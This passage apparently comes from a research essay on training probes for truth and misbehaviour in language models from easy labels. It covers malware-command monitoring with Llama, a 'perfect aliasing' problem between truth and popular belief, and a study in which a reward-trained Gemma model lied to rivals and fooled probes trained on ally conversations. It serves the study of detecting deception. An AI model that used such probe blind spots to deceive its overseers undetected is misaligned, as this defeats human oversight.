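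Training on easy labels alone clearly worked in one case. Canavan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to judge sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the probe trained only on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87, and no other method exceeded 0.75. The number probe had an advantage because it never used the unbalanced training set. On the 8-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was only 0.67.

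Even the 0.87 may partly reflect which model wrote the commands. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A probe that detected only the weaker model's commands would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one 58% of the time and tie otherwise, giving an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42/2, or 0.79.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, also say that training on easy data doesn't work very well when the hard data differ enough. The table shows why with four invented probes and their accuracies.

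| What the probe tracks | Easy questions | Hard questions | Decision from easy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in every subject | 98% | 90% | Keep |
| What people believe | 98% | 60% | Keep |
| Political leaning | 50% | 50% | Reject |
| Truth in the hard subject only | 50% | 90% | Reject |

Easy labels correctly rule out the political probe, but they also rule out a good probe that works only in the hard subject, and they can't separate truth from popular belief.

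### A competitor that is right about every easy question

The most serious objection to easy labels is that they don't separate truth from popular belief, and adding more of them won't help. If a probe for truth and a probe for popular belief give the same answers to every easy question, 10,000 easy labels are no better than ten for telling the two probes apart.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are identical, so labels from those conversations can't show which of the two a probe has learned.

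A Gemma-2-9B model trained by reward lied in every rival conversation in the test. A probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival ones, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. Adding labelled rival conversations to the training set raised the AUROC to 1.000. The second probe also had twice as many examples, but quantity alone seems unlikely to reverse a ranking.

A probe that scored well on the easy kind of conversation could still do badly on the harder kind. In a version with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were 100% accurate on new ally conversations, but on the same set of rival conversations, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080.

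The remedy is to find labelled questions on which the two features differ. For human belief, these are questions that people often get wrong and whose labels don't come from human judgment. One task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, with labels taken from the bloggers' self-reported gender. Five recruited annotators were right 60% of the time, while the method that searches for mutually predictable labels reached about 80%. Two sets of answers with those accuracies must differ on at least 20% of the questions, so the method wasn't just reproducing what these annotators would say.

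A researcher could use the same test to reject a probe that tracked the annotators' guesses, but not one that tracked the guesses of a much better judge who was also right 80% of the time. To reject the second probe, the researcher would need labelled questions that the better judge gets wrong, and these become rarer as the judge improves.
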